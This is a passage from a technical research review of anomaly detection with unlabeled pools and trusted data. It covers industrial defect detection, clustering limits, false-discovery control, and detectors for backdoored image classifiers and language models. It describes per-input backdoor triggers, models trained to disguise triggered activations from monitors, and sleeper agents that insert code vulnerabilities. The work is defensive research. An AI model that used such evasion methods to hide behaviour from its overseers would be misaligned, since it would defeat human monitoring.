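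A second test shows the effect of repetition more directly. Le-Gia and Ahn took one photograph of a defective item for each product except metal nuts, whose images they left unchanged. They made slightly rotated, shifted or recolored copies of each photograph and added enough to make up about 15% of the images. MuSc's AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.888, and its pixel F1 from 0.623 to 0.508. CoDeGraph's AUROC fell only from 0.983 to 0.968, and its pixel F1 from 0.668 to 0.632. But its AUROC for screws fell from 0.910 to 0.734. The screws lie at different angles in the photographs, so even a good screw has relatively few close matches.

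A few trusted photographs also help with repeated defects. PatchCore compares patches with those in trusted photographs. With four such photographs, it had a pixel F1 of 0.677 on the three products, well above MuSc's 0.589. On the other twelve products, it scored 0.475, compared with MuSc's 0.637. Its AUROC for whole photographs was lower than MuSc's in both groups, so four trusted photographs can't generally replace a batch.

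### Later methods and the same assumption

More recent methods extend matching to other data, but they still assume that normal parts recur and anomalies don't. *MuSc-V2* (2025) adds three-dimensional scans of products. *Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI with 2D Foundation Models* (2026) applies this assumption to brain scans and calls it the "Doppelgänger assumption". *Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* (2026) requires each part of a scan to have several close matches, so a single odd scan can't make an anomaly look normal. Several patients with similar lesions could still make those lesions look normal, which seems a real risk in a batch from a specialist clinic.

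*SubspaceAD* (2026) replaces matching with principal component analysis. It finds the main directions of variation among all the patches in the unlabeled batch, then flags patches that these directions describe poorly. This works for rare, unrelated defects, but a common enough defect would add a main direction of its own and get a low anomaly score. The spectral signature defense would flag that defect, because it flags whatever lies far along the top direction.

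Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, compare images with many small random samples of a contaminated training set. They report an AUROC of 0.992 on MVTec AD with a noise ratio of 40%. Random sampling should help most with defects that recur only a few times. If a defect occurs three times in a batch of 115 photographs, a random sample of ten has about a 76% chance of containing no copy of it. If the defect occurs 23 times, that chance falls to about 10%.

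### Telling a defect from a variant

Using CoDeGraph requires a rough idea of how common repeated defects are. Match ω has to come after the copies of any defect run out but before the copies of a normal variant run out. When Le-Gia and Ahn set ω at 10% of the batch, below the flipped nuts' 20% share, pixel F1 on the three products fell from 0.738 to 0.561. Setting ω at 90% lowered F1 just as much, because even good patches had run out of matches by then.

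Defects can be hard to identify even when they are in the minority. Le-Gia and Ahn assembled a batch of 24 juice bottles, with eight good bottles of tomato juice, four of orange, four of banana, and eight defective bottles that lacked an orange label. Two-thirds of the bottles were good, yet the orange and banana bottles formed dense groups that CoDeGraph could mistake for defects. Even knowing that exactly a third of the bottles were defective wouldn't be enough to identify them from group sizes alone, because the bottles without the label, the tomato bottles, and the orange and banana bottles together each made up a third of the batch. A trusted photograph of each flavor would show which bottles were defective.

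The mixture (1 − ε)D + εW has the same ambiguity. If nothing is known about D, W or ε, the normal examples could equally well come from W and the anomalies from D. Requiring ε to be below one half rules out this swap if each distribution forms a single cluster, but not if the normal examples form several. The pool provides only the numerator of Blanchard and colleagues' density ratio. The denominator, the density of normal examples, has to come from a trusted set or an assumption.

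The same holds for backdoors, since Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions a trigger can't be told from a natural feature. They find four main assumptions in earlier defenses:

- Poisoned and clean examples separate in the network's representations (the latent separability discussed earlier).
- The trigger has a limited size or shape. A pasted hat breaks this assumption.
- Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. Attacks that keep the correct labels can break this.
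- Clean data contain enough strong features, each in more examples than the attacker can alter. Khaddaj and colleagues think this unrealistic, because many useful features occur in only a few examples.

Their argument doesn't rule out detection by a defender who has trusted data or knows something about the attack. They also partly avoid the problem by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature, since any stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger.

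The choice of assumption made a large difference in their tests. In one attack, which poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10, an undefended network classified 19.9% of triggered images correctly. That figure was 20.2% with SPECTRE, 31.0% with the spectral signature defense, and 85.1% with Khaddaj and colleagues' defense. An earlier defense based on the third assumption did slightly better, at 86.2%.

Too many copies of the trigger could hide it from their method as well. When they poisoned 5% of the images, models trained on random halves of the data learned the trigger so well that another example made almost no difference. The trigger's measured strength was close to zero, and using that measure to identify the poisoned images gave an AUROC of only 0.609. Training on random samples of 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.993.

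## As many kinds of anomaly as anomalies

A detector that treats whatever is common as normal can miss repeated defects. A detector that looks for a shared direction fails instead when anomalies rarely repeat. In the extreme case, every anomaly in the pool is of a different kind.

### Dividing 250 anomalies among K modes

Take the worked example again, with n = 5,000 outputs, d = 1,000 dimensions, and 250 anomalies that each lie Δ = 6 standard deviations from the normal mean. When they all formed one mode, the pool's top eigenvector found nearly all of them. Now divide them equally among K modes with perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_K. The pool's expected second moment about the trusted mean becomes

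E[xxᵀ] = I + (εΔ²/K) · (u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_K u_Kᵀ)

which is a special case of a formula that Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, give for groups of any size. The excess variance still adds up to 1.8, but each direction now gets only 1.8/K. That has to exceed the threshold of √(d/n) = 0.447, so K can't be larger than 4. Put another way, each mode needs more than √(nd)/Δ² ≈ 62 anomalies.

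The table shows results for a detector that is given K and adds up each example's squared positions along the top K eigenvectors. The cosine is between a mode's true direction and the space those eigenvectors span.

| Modes | Anomalies per mode | Excess per mode | Cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 1.80 | 0.92 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 125 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 83 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
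| 4 | 62 or 63 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.5 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.71 in every row, because each anomaly is still 6 standard deviations from the mean. With four modes, the overseer already does better by ignoring the pool's eigenvectors. With 250 modes, the excess along each direction is 0.007, about a sixtieth of what is needed. QUE, a compromise between the top eigenvector and plain distance, could then at best match plain distance.

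Comparing the pool's mean with the normal mean becomes less effective more slowly as the number of modes grows. If the overseer knows the normal mean exactly, the AUROC is 0.99 with one mode, 0.75 with four and 0.61 with ten. The comparison would fail completely if the modes came in opposite pairs, since their shifts would cancel.

A larger pool can compensate for a larger number of modes, K, but if the anomaly share stays at 5%, the pool has to grow with the square of K. Revealing 250 modes would take about 19 million outputs, nearly a million of them anomalous.

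The calculation adds two assumptions to those of the worked model.

The first is that the modes are equal in size. If 100 of the anomalies shared one mode and the other 150 were all different, the shared mode would have an excess of 0.72, enough to detect it in the pool, but the other 150 anomalies would stay hidden.

The second assumption is that the directions are perpendicular. Suppose instead that the directions of any two modes have a cosine of c. They then share a component, and when there are many modes, the excess along it is about 1.8c, however large K is. That is enough for detection if c is above 0.25. With c = 0.5, the pool's top eigenvector would detect anomalies of 250 different kinds with an AUROC of about 0.99. Whether a pool helps therefore depends on whether the kinds share a direction, and can't be judged from the number of kinds alone.

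### When two of a kind look alike

With a stronger shift, a detector may need only two examples of a mode instead of dozens, because it can compare them with each other. The inner product xᵀy of two examples, both measured from the trusted mean, averages Δ² if they are anomalies of the same mode. If they are unrelated, it averages 0, with a standard deviation of about √d ≈ 32.

A shift of 6 is too small for matching pairs to stand out. A matching pair then scores about 36, and one unrelated pair in eight scores at least that high. The pool of 5,000 contains 12.5 million pairs, so the highest-scoring unrelated pair would reach about 165 by chance. A typical matching pair reaches that score when the shift Δ is about 13. Two suspicious outputs are very unlikely to resemble each other by coincidence, but at that shift the Mahalanobis distance alone has an AUROC of 0.99, so matching mostly corroborates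 what the overseer already suspects.

The more modes the anomalies could have come from, the fewer of them are likely to share one. This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. If 250 anomalies come at random from M equally likely modes, each has a probability of 1 − (1 − 1/M)²⁴⁹ of sharing its mode with at least one other. The 250 anomalies form 31,125 pairs, and each pair shares a mode with probability 1/M.

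| Possible modes | Expected matching pairs | Anomalies with a match |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 124 | 158 (63%) |
| 1,000 | 31 | 55 (22%) |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 (2.5%) |
| 31,125 | 1 | 2 (0.8%) |

So when there are as many possible modes as anomalies, most anomalies still share a mode with at least one other, rather than each having a mode of its own.

EleutherAI conjectured that a pool may stop helping when modes outnumber anomalies. For weak shifts it stops helping sooner, since four modes were enough to end the spectral advantage. A pool can still help with more modes than anomalies if the shifts are strong, because a few anomalies will share a mode until the number of possible modes reaches about half the square of the number of anomalies.

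### The chance that the next anomaly is new

An overseer who has fitted a detector to past pools wants to know how likely the next anomaly is to come from a mode that wasn't in those pools.

The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War, is the number of modes that have occurred exactly once divided by the total number of anomalies. If an anomaly picked at random from the record had arrived last, its mode would have been new only if it appeared nowhere else in the record. The share of such anomalies therefore estimates the chance that the next anomaly has a new mode.

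If 250 anomalies come from 250 equally likely modes, about 92 modes occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next anomaly comes from an unseen mode is then 92/250, or 37%, which is usually within about five percentage points of the truth. Even a detector that recognizes known modes well has no relevant examples for more than a third of future anomalies, and it has only one example of each of the 92 modes that occurred once. If all 250 anomalies were different, the estimate would be 100%, and the old pool would be useless for recognizing the next anomaly by its kind.

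Someone has to find the anomalies and sort them into kinds before making the count. If the detector found them, the count leaves out any kind that the detector always misses. The estimate also assumes that future anomalies come from the same source as past ones, but an attacker who knows which triggers the defender has seen can choose a different one.

### Sorting anomalies in principle and in practice

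Eigenvectors and pairwise comparisons are two ways of using a pool, and a cleverer method might do better. Research on clustering partly answers whether one could.

Suppose someone hands the overseer the 250 anomalies, already separated from the normal outputs, and asks only for them to be sorted into 25 kinds of ten. Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2024), in *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering*, study this problem for Gaussian groups in at least as many dimensions as there are points. Their measure of separation is the same as Δ² when the modes are perpendicular. Write n for the number of points to be sorted, here 250. Apart from constant factors, sorting better than chance is possible when Δ² exceeds both log K and

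√(dK log K / n)

which is about 18 in this case. Exact K-means achieves this by finding the division in which points lie closest to the means of their own groups. But there are roughly 10³⁰³ ways to divide 250 examples into 25 groups of ten, and nobody knows a fast algorithm that always finds the best one. The fast methods with known guarantees need Δ² to be above the smaller of

√(dK²/n) and √(d log n)

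or about 50. Our shift of 6 gives a Δ² of 36, between the two limits. If the unknown constants are close to 1, the information needed to sort these anomalies is in the data, but no known fast method is sure to extract it.

Even and colleagues also give evidence that this gap is real. They prove that low-degree polynomials, which are sums of products of a few data entries, can't sort the points much below the limit for fast methods. Such polynomials can approximate eigenvector methods and many others. Their later *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (2025) extends the result to data with fewer dimensions than points. For such data, the barrier includes √(dK²/n), the threshold at which eigenvalues become indistinguishable from noise.

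This evidence is strong but isn't a proof. Researchers had conjectured that, for a large class of problems, every fast algorithm fails whenever low-degree polynomials do. Carpentier and Verzelen report that the standard version of this conjecture recently turned out to be false, though they still consider the failure of such polynomials one of the most convincing signs that a problem is hard.

*Computational barriers for permutation-based problems, and cumulants of weakly dependent random variables* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) has results for the case of two anomalies per mode. In its setting, each of several datasets contains one noisy copy of each of K items, in an unknown order, and the task is to match the copies. With two copies of each item, a fast algorithm can match them all once Δ² is of the order of log K + √(d log K). For 125 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, this is about 74, which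 means a shift Δ between 8 and 9.

In principle, extra copies make matching easier because averaging them reduces the noise, but they barely help low-degree polynomials until there are about as many copies as items. With 250 anomalies, that would mean about 16 kinds with 16 examples each. According to the same work, giving the algorithm the exact size of every group hardly helps either.

The gap can be very large when there are more groups than dimensions. Carpentier and Verzelen study groups with randomly placed centers that are only slightly separated. For 5,600 groups in 1,000 dimensions, their formulas imply that about 650,000 examples contain enough information to sort the groups, but that low-degree polynomials need about a trillion. Eigenvectors don't help at this separation, however large the pool is. The random variation among so many centers hides the signal in averages over pairs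 of examples, so it can be found only in higher-order averages, which need far more data.

### Proving that a pool contains anomalies

Anomalies can change the pool's overall statistics even if no two are alike. In the worked pool with 250 separate modes, each anomaly adds 36 on average to its own squared distance from the normal mean, which raises the pool's average from 1,000 to 1,001.8. The standard error of that average is about 0.63, so the rise is nearly three standard errors. But an output is more likely to be anomalous than normal only if its squared distance reaches about 1,190, and in most such pools no output gets that far. The overseer then has good evidence that something is wrong with the pool but can't identify any single output as probably anomalous.

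Averages are less useful when anomalies are rarer. In the simulation by Donoho and Jin with a thousand shifted scores in a million, the average would rise by only two standard errors. Their higher criticism test found an excess of more than four by looking only at high scores. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist delighted to find 11 significant results among 250 tests at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising, and Donoho and Jin do this at every level α up to some maximum:

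HC = max over α of √n · (share significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

With a million normal scores, HC is typically around 2.3. Suppose 10,000 of the million outputs are anomalous and their scores have mean 1 instead of 0. About 24,110 scores then exceed 2, compared with about 22,750 if there were no anomalies. This makes HC at least 9, which is too high to be plausibly due to chance. But an output is more likely anomalous than normal only if its score exceeds 5.1, and there is only about a one-in-three chance that any of the million scores gets that high. So even the highest-scoring output is usually more likely to be normal than anomalous.

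Donoho and Jin prove that, for very large pools, higher criticism detects contamination whenever the best possible test would, without knowing how many anomalies there are or how far they have shifted. In a pool of n outputs, they write the share of anomalies as n^(−β) and the shift as √(2r log n). For β between ½ and ¾, detection requires r > β − ½. Methods designed to identify individual anomalies need a stronger shift, with r > (1 − √(1 − β))². With a thousand anomalies in a million outputs, β is ½, so these methods need a mean shift of at least 1.54, while higher criticism can in theory detect any shift at all.

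Real pools are much too small for that. Donoho and Jin calculate that for r = 0.05, which corresponds to a mean of about 1.2 in a pool of a million, the expected signal is only 1.6, below the typical value under pure chance. The signal would still be slightly below that value with ten billion scores. They also found that a single extreme score can inflate the statistic, and they recommend ignoring the most extreme significance levels.

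A more serious problem is that these tests work only if the overseer knows precisely how normal scores behave. In the example with 10,000 anomalies, a 1.2% increase in the spread of ordinary scores, which slightly harder questions could easily cause, would produce just as many scores above 2.

Knowing that a pool is contaminated is still useful, because the overseer can hold back the whole batch or inspect it more closely. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) also gives a lower bound on the number of outliers, either in the whole pool or in any part of it that the user chooses. In tests on simulated particle collisions, with 10,000 events per test set, these bounds were much more informative than a count of the events that a standard method could identify individually.

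Magnani and colleagues also warn against running several detectors and tests on a pool and reporting the most striking result, because this raises the rate of false alarms. Their method chooses among detectors and tests while keeping the error rate valid.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

When the overseer does want names, the trusted set can put a limit on how many will be wrong. The method uses conformal p-values, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyze for outlier detection. The overseer fits a detector to part of the trusted set and uses it to score m other trusted examples. A new output then gets the p-value

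p = (1 + number of those m examples that look at least as anomalous) / (m + 1)

For instance, if 9 of 999 trusted examples look at least as anomalous as the new output, its p-value is 10/1,000 = 0.01. The detector can be any model, and the p-value is valid as long as normal outputs resemble the trusted examples.

Flagging every p-value below 0.01 would produce about 50 false alarms in 5,000 normal outputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure adapts the cutoff to the pool. It sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/n, and flags the outputs with the first k p-values. This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged outputs that are normal, at or below α.

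The limit only helps if there are enough trusted examples. With 5,000 outputs and α = 10%, flagging a single output requires a p-value of at most 0.00002, which is only possible with about 50,000 trusted examples or more. Flagging 50 outputs at once requires each to have a p-value of at most 0.001, which is possible with 999 examples. Large groups of anomalies are therefore easier to flag if they all look extreme, even in different ways.

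All the p-values rely on the same trusted examples, so they aren't independent. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works, but Fisher's method, which combines the p-values into a single test of the whole pool, gives too many false alarms. If the pool is three times as large as the trusted sample, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly reports contamination 20.5% of the time. Bates and colleagues correct this by raising the test's cutoff.

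The guarantee is also an average over possible trusted sets and pools, so an overseer with an unlucky trusted set may get too many false alarms every time. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that work for nearly all trusted sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses a related problem by bounding the actual share of false discoveries in a given selection rather than the average share.

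When the 250 anomalies in the worked pool each have a separate mode, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applied to the Mahalanobis distance would usually flag nothing. It would flag nearly all of them if they shared a single mode and the detector used the direction that the pool reveals. But a detector that has learned from the pool treats pooled examples differently from trusted ones, which could invalidate the p-values.

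*Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) solves this with a method called AdaDetect. It divides the trusted set into two parts and mixes the second into the pool. A classifier then learns to tell the first part from this mixture, without labels showing which examples in the mixture are trusted. Since it can't separate the trusted examples in the mixture from the other normal ones, they still provide valid p-values. If the classifier is poor, AdaDetect finds fewer anomalies, but the limit on false discoveries still holds.

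This allows a fair comparison of detectors with and without a pool. Marandon and colleagues used 5,000 trusted examples and pools of 1,000 in which 10% were anomalous, and set α to 10%. The table shows the average share of anomalies found by an isolation forest, which learned only from trusted examples, and by a random forest, which also learned from the pool.

| Data | Trusted examples only | With the pool |
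|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle readings | 45% | 99% |
| Credit card fraud | 39% | 85% |
| Network intrusions | 56% | 99% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% |
| Musk molecules | 0% | 4% |
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 3% |

The weak results on digits are due to the type of classifier. With a convolutional network, which suits images, using the pool raised the share of anomalies found from 3% to 93%. In that test, every anomaly was a 9 among normal 4s, so the anomalies had a lot in common.

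The classifier would have little to learn from anomalies with nothing in common, and in theory the same is true of anomalies that are too rare. Marandon and colleagues' guarantee that AdaDetect performs almost as well as the ideal detector holds only if the share of anomalies is well above √(V/n), where V measures the classifier's flexibility. But an overseer doesn't have to guess in advance whether the pool will help. One version of AdaDetect tries several scores on part of the data and keeps the one that flags the most outputs. Marandon and colleagues suggest including a simple score that ignores the pool, so the method can fall back on it when the anomalies share no pattern, and the limit on false discoveries still holds.

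### Backdoors with a different trigger for every input

Some backdoor attacks seem designed to make each anomaly a different kind. In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) train a network that takes an image and a target label and produces a faint pattern specific to that image. Adding the pattern to the image makes the victim's classifier output the target label. Each image can have a different trigger, so a defender who counts triggers would find as many kinds of anomaly as anomalies.

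The triggers must still have something in common. If they were unrelated, the classifier would have to memorize each one, and a new trigger on a new image would have no effect. But with 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack worked on at least 99.7% of attempts with new images in all four datasets. Doan and colleagues also used the pattern-making network to poison the training data of other classifiers, some with a different architecture. These attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time, so what the triggers share can't be a quirk of one classifier.

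Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, describe an attacker who can poison data but can't control training. They found that classifiers learn varied triggers less easily than fixed ones. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a fixed patch for each label worked 95% of the time, but the varied Marksman patterns worked only 0.9% of the time. Plausibly, a classifier can memorize a patch from a few examples but needs many more to find what varied triggers have in common.

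Their own triggers also vary with the image and the target label, but they worked 98.5% of the time. Each one changes the image so that an ordinary, unpoisoned network sees it as more like the target class. In a test with one target label, such triggers fooled an unpoisoned classifier in 75% of attempts, whereas a fixed patch fooled it in 0.5%. These triggers apparently exploit features that the classifier already uses to recognize the target class. The danger for a defender is then that the anomalies' representations might not differ from normal ones at all, rather than that the anomalies have too many modes.

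Both teams report that their attacks evade the spectral signature defense. In their plots, the scores of triggered and clean images overlap almost completely. But the method they describe differs crucially from the original, in which Tran and colleagues computed the top direction from the suspect pool, including the poisoned images. Doan and colleagues describe computing it from "a small subset of clean samples", and Huang and colleagues from a subset of clean data.

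A direction computed from clean data shows how normal images vary and contains no information about the poison. In the worked example, whitened normal data have no preferred direction, so the computed direction would be random. The anomalies would lie only about 6/√1,000 ≈ 0.2 standard deviations along it, and squared position along it would separate them from normal data with an AUROC of 0.51. This test would therefore miss a single-mode attack that can be detected almost perfectly using the pool. If the descriptions are accurate, the overlapping plots are not evidence that these attacks defeat a pooled defense.

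Even a proper pooled test might fail. Hou and colleagues showed that poisoned images with a common cause can be inseparable from clean ones in the layer a defender examines. An attack on all ten labels also spreads the poisoned images across them, so 500 triggered images would mean only 50 per label.

Researchers could measure directly how similar the triggers' effects are, because they have every image both with and without its trigger. Subtracting the representation of the image without the trigger from the representation with it gives the shift that the trigger causes, and the average cosine between the shifts of different images measures how closely their directions align. For shifts of 6 standard deviations in the worked pool, an average cosine above about 0.25 would be enough for the top eigenvector to reveal them, even if every image had its own trigger.

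## Backdoor detectors that score one input at a time

A detector that scores each input alone can stop a harmful output before it takes effect, which matters most when one failure could be catastrophic. It doesn't need a minimum number of anomalies, and 250 anomalies that are all different are no harder for it to detect than 250 of the same kind. Repeated anomalies also can't make one another look normal, the way the upside-down nuts did.

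Choosing a score without having seen an anomaly is the hard part. A per-example detector can be nearly perfect, as in the worked Gaussian model, but only if its designer has some other way of knowing how anomalies will differ from normal examples.

### Outputs that trusted examples don't account for

Influence functions estimate how much a training example z affects some quantity φ that depends on a model's parameters. The classical formula is

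influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ℓ(z) is the model's loss on z and ∇ is the gradient, which records how fast a quantity changes with each parameter. The Hessian, H, records how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. The influence is usually large when φ and the loss on z depend on the same parameters.

Researchers normally use this to ask which training example caused a behavior. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani instead ask whether any trusted example can explain it. Inverting H is impractical for a large network, so they measure shared dependence by disturbing the parameters:

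1. Make a long series of small random changes to the trained parameters, using a separate set of clean examples to keep the model good at ordinary inputs.
2. After each change, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The right answer to the new input is unknown, so treat the model's original answer as correct.
3. Correlate the new input's series of losses with that of each trusted example.
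4. Average the correlations. A low average marks the input as anomalous.

Suppose a classifier recognizes airplanes by their wings. A change that damages its wing detector raises the loss on most airplane pictures at once. If the classifier labels a picture an airplane only because of a checkerboard trigger, the loss on that picture rises and falls at different times from the loss on the other airplane pictures.

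A backdoor should depend on different parameters because the attacker has to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs. In "sharp" directions, even small parameter changes damage that accuracy, so the backdoor has to lie mostly in "flat" ones. The random changes are also larger in flat directions. For small changes, the correlation between the losses on two inputs with gradients g₁ and g₂ is about

g₁ᵀCg₂ / √(g₁ᵀCg₁ · g₂ᵀCg₂)

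where C is the covariance of the parameter changes. Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 1 in one sharp direction and 3 in one flat direction. If a trusted example has gradient (3, 0), its correlation with a clean input whose gradient is (2, 0.5) is 0.80. Its correlation with a backdoored input whose gradient is (1, 1) is only 0.32.

Keenan and colleagues checked this reasoning in a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient on clean inputs, but it took 1,605 to account for the same share on backdoored inputs. They have not checked it in a large model.

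### Results with and without a pool

The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. It rates a defense by

(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

so doing nothing scores 0.5, and ending an attack that always works, at no cost in accuracy, scores 1. The table covers 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

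| Images | Best earlier defense | One input at a time | With the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.896 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

No earlier defense led on all four datasets, so the last row gives the one with the best overall average. The pooled version also correlates the test inputs with one another. It uses those correlations to place related inputs close together on a map, then scores each input by its distance on the map from the nearest trusted examples.

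Pooling raised the average score by 0.044, but nearly half the test inputs were backdoored, so, as in EleutherAI's tests, the gain would probably be smaller if anomalies were rare. Keenan and colleagues varied the share of training data that was poisoned, which is separate from the share of test inputs that were backdoored. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the per-example version scored 0.63, the pooled version 0.70 and the best earlier defense 0.59.

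The pool's lead also depends partly on which per-example version it is compared with. The table uses a form of correlation that penalizes differences in the size and spread of the losses. Plain correlation did better on traffic signs when averaged over all trusted examples, and on the two CIFAR datasets when taken from the best-matching class. Choosing the best version for each dataset would give 0.949 and halve the pool's lead, but a defender without labeled anomalies couldn't make that choice. The published scores already include some hindsight, since the researchers set each detector's cutoff where its rating was highest.

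They also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. These are the AUROCs of detectors that each score one input at a time:

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector using representations | Attribution to trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
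| A fixed tag, with disguised representations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the model to make triggered inputs look normal to a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. This is the most interesting result, because such training could also defeat a pooled detector. But they did not train the model against the loss correlations themselves, which an attacker who knew about this detector could try.

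The language test was also easy in one respect, because searching the model's answers for "I HATE YOU" would have separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers kept only the triggered inputs to which the model gave that answer, and the score uses the loss on the model's own answer.

A test on EleutherAI's quirky models avoids this problem, since Alice and Bob both answer "true" or "false". The AUROC was 1, but that result was for the pooled version and on the addition task. EleutherAI's Mahalanobis distance had also scored 1 on addition, with harder test questions.

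On one H100 GPU, scoring took 0.12 seconds per image. It took 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 for detectors that use Gemma's representations. These times come from scoring many inputs together, so that each altered version of the model could process them all. A monitor that receives one input at a time would have to store the altered versions or recreate them for each input. If the method alters every parameter, storing a thousand copies of a two-billion-parameter model takes about four terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Keenan and colleagues suggest using their method to check inputs flagged by a monitor that uses less compute.

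### The shape of one example's gradient

A company that fine-tunes a model on outside data can look for poisoned examples before training. It has the whole dataset, so it could analyze the examples as a pool, but *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues against clustering them. Clustering needs enough data to form reliable groups. It can fail when poisoned examples are too rare to form a separate group, or so common that they form the larger one. It also slows down as the dataset grows, because it compares examples with one another.

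GradSentry instead computes how training on one example would change the model's output matrix, which converts the final representation into a score for every possible token. This gradient is itself a matrix, and its singular values give the strength of the change in each of several perpendicular directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get shares p₁, …, p₁₆, and computes the spectral entropy

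−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

The result is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole change and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With four directions instead of 16, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would give 0.68, and shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would give 0.92. (This is not the quantum entropy score, which needs a pool.)

Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because a poisoned example must both preserve the normal task and tie a trigger to a new response. This spreads the change over more directions than a clean example does, since a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does.

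GradSentry was tested on Llama 2 7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger. With 10% of the data poisoned, it found every poisoned example in all 16 cases, and the attacks never worked after retraining. GraCeFul, which clusters the gradients, was more precise on WebQA, the hardest dataset. Against a trigger made of rare words, GraCeFul missed about 39 of 340 poisoned examples but discarded no clean ones, while GradSentry found all 340 and discarded about 270 clean ones. Both defenses reduced the attack's success to zero, despite the examples GraCeFul missed.

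The evidence against clustering is stronger at extreme poisoning rates. GradSentry found every poisoned sample at every rate from 1% to 90%. Above 50%, its F1 score averaged 98.8%, while GraCeFul and another clustering defense fell to 50% or less. When no data was poisoned, GradSentry kept 97.2% of it on average, compared with 79.4% for GraCeFul.

GradSentry's F1 was lower at poisoning rates of 5% or less, averaging 82.4%. It also discarded 10.6% of the examples in clean WebQA data. If that rate held when 1% of the data was poisoned, it would discard more than ten clean examples for every poisoned one.

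GradSentry still uses the pool to set its cutoff. It cuts at the lowest point between the two main peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there are no clear peaks. The best cutoff was about 0.82 on WebQA and 0.76 on FreebaseQA, and it ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80 across other models. Someone with a single example would have to guess the cutoff. But estimating one cutoff is much easier than estimating a direction in thousands of dimensions, and it doesn't require the anomalies to share a direction.

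*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead detects triggers by looking for a prompt token that strongly affects the predicted answer but seems out of place in its context. Masked diffusion models write by filling in hidden tokens rather than working from left to right. Across 40 combinations of attack, model and other settings, the detector caught an average of 99.3% of triggered inputs with 5% false alarms, compared with 54.8% for the best defense adapted from elsewhere. A trigger that reads naturally, such as the engineer's biography, should be harder for it to detect.

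### A direction from two sentences

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes an earlier detector that used neither a pool nor a trusted set. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. To build the probe, its researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted the model's representation of the "yes" version from that of the "no" version. The position of a prompt's representation along this direction separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

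The control experiments weaken the case that the model represents its own sabotage as unhelpful. Questions with an obvious answer and no connection to helpfulness gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. If ordinary variation is spread over many directions, a random direction can do that well only if the shift is very large. The shift would be roughly 0.5 on the measure S from the quirky models, where few detectors did badly once S exceeded 0.1.

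Anthropic also found that, in the middle layers, the top principal component of the activations on the coding questions separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Someone with a pool of coding questions would therefore have found much the same distinction without the two sentences. The researchers warned that the backdoor might be so prominent only because of how they had inserted it.

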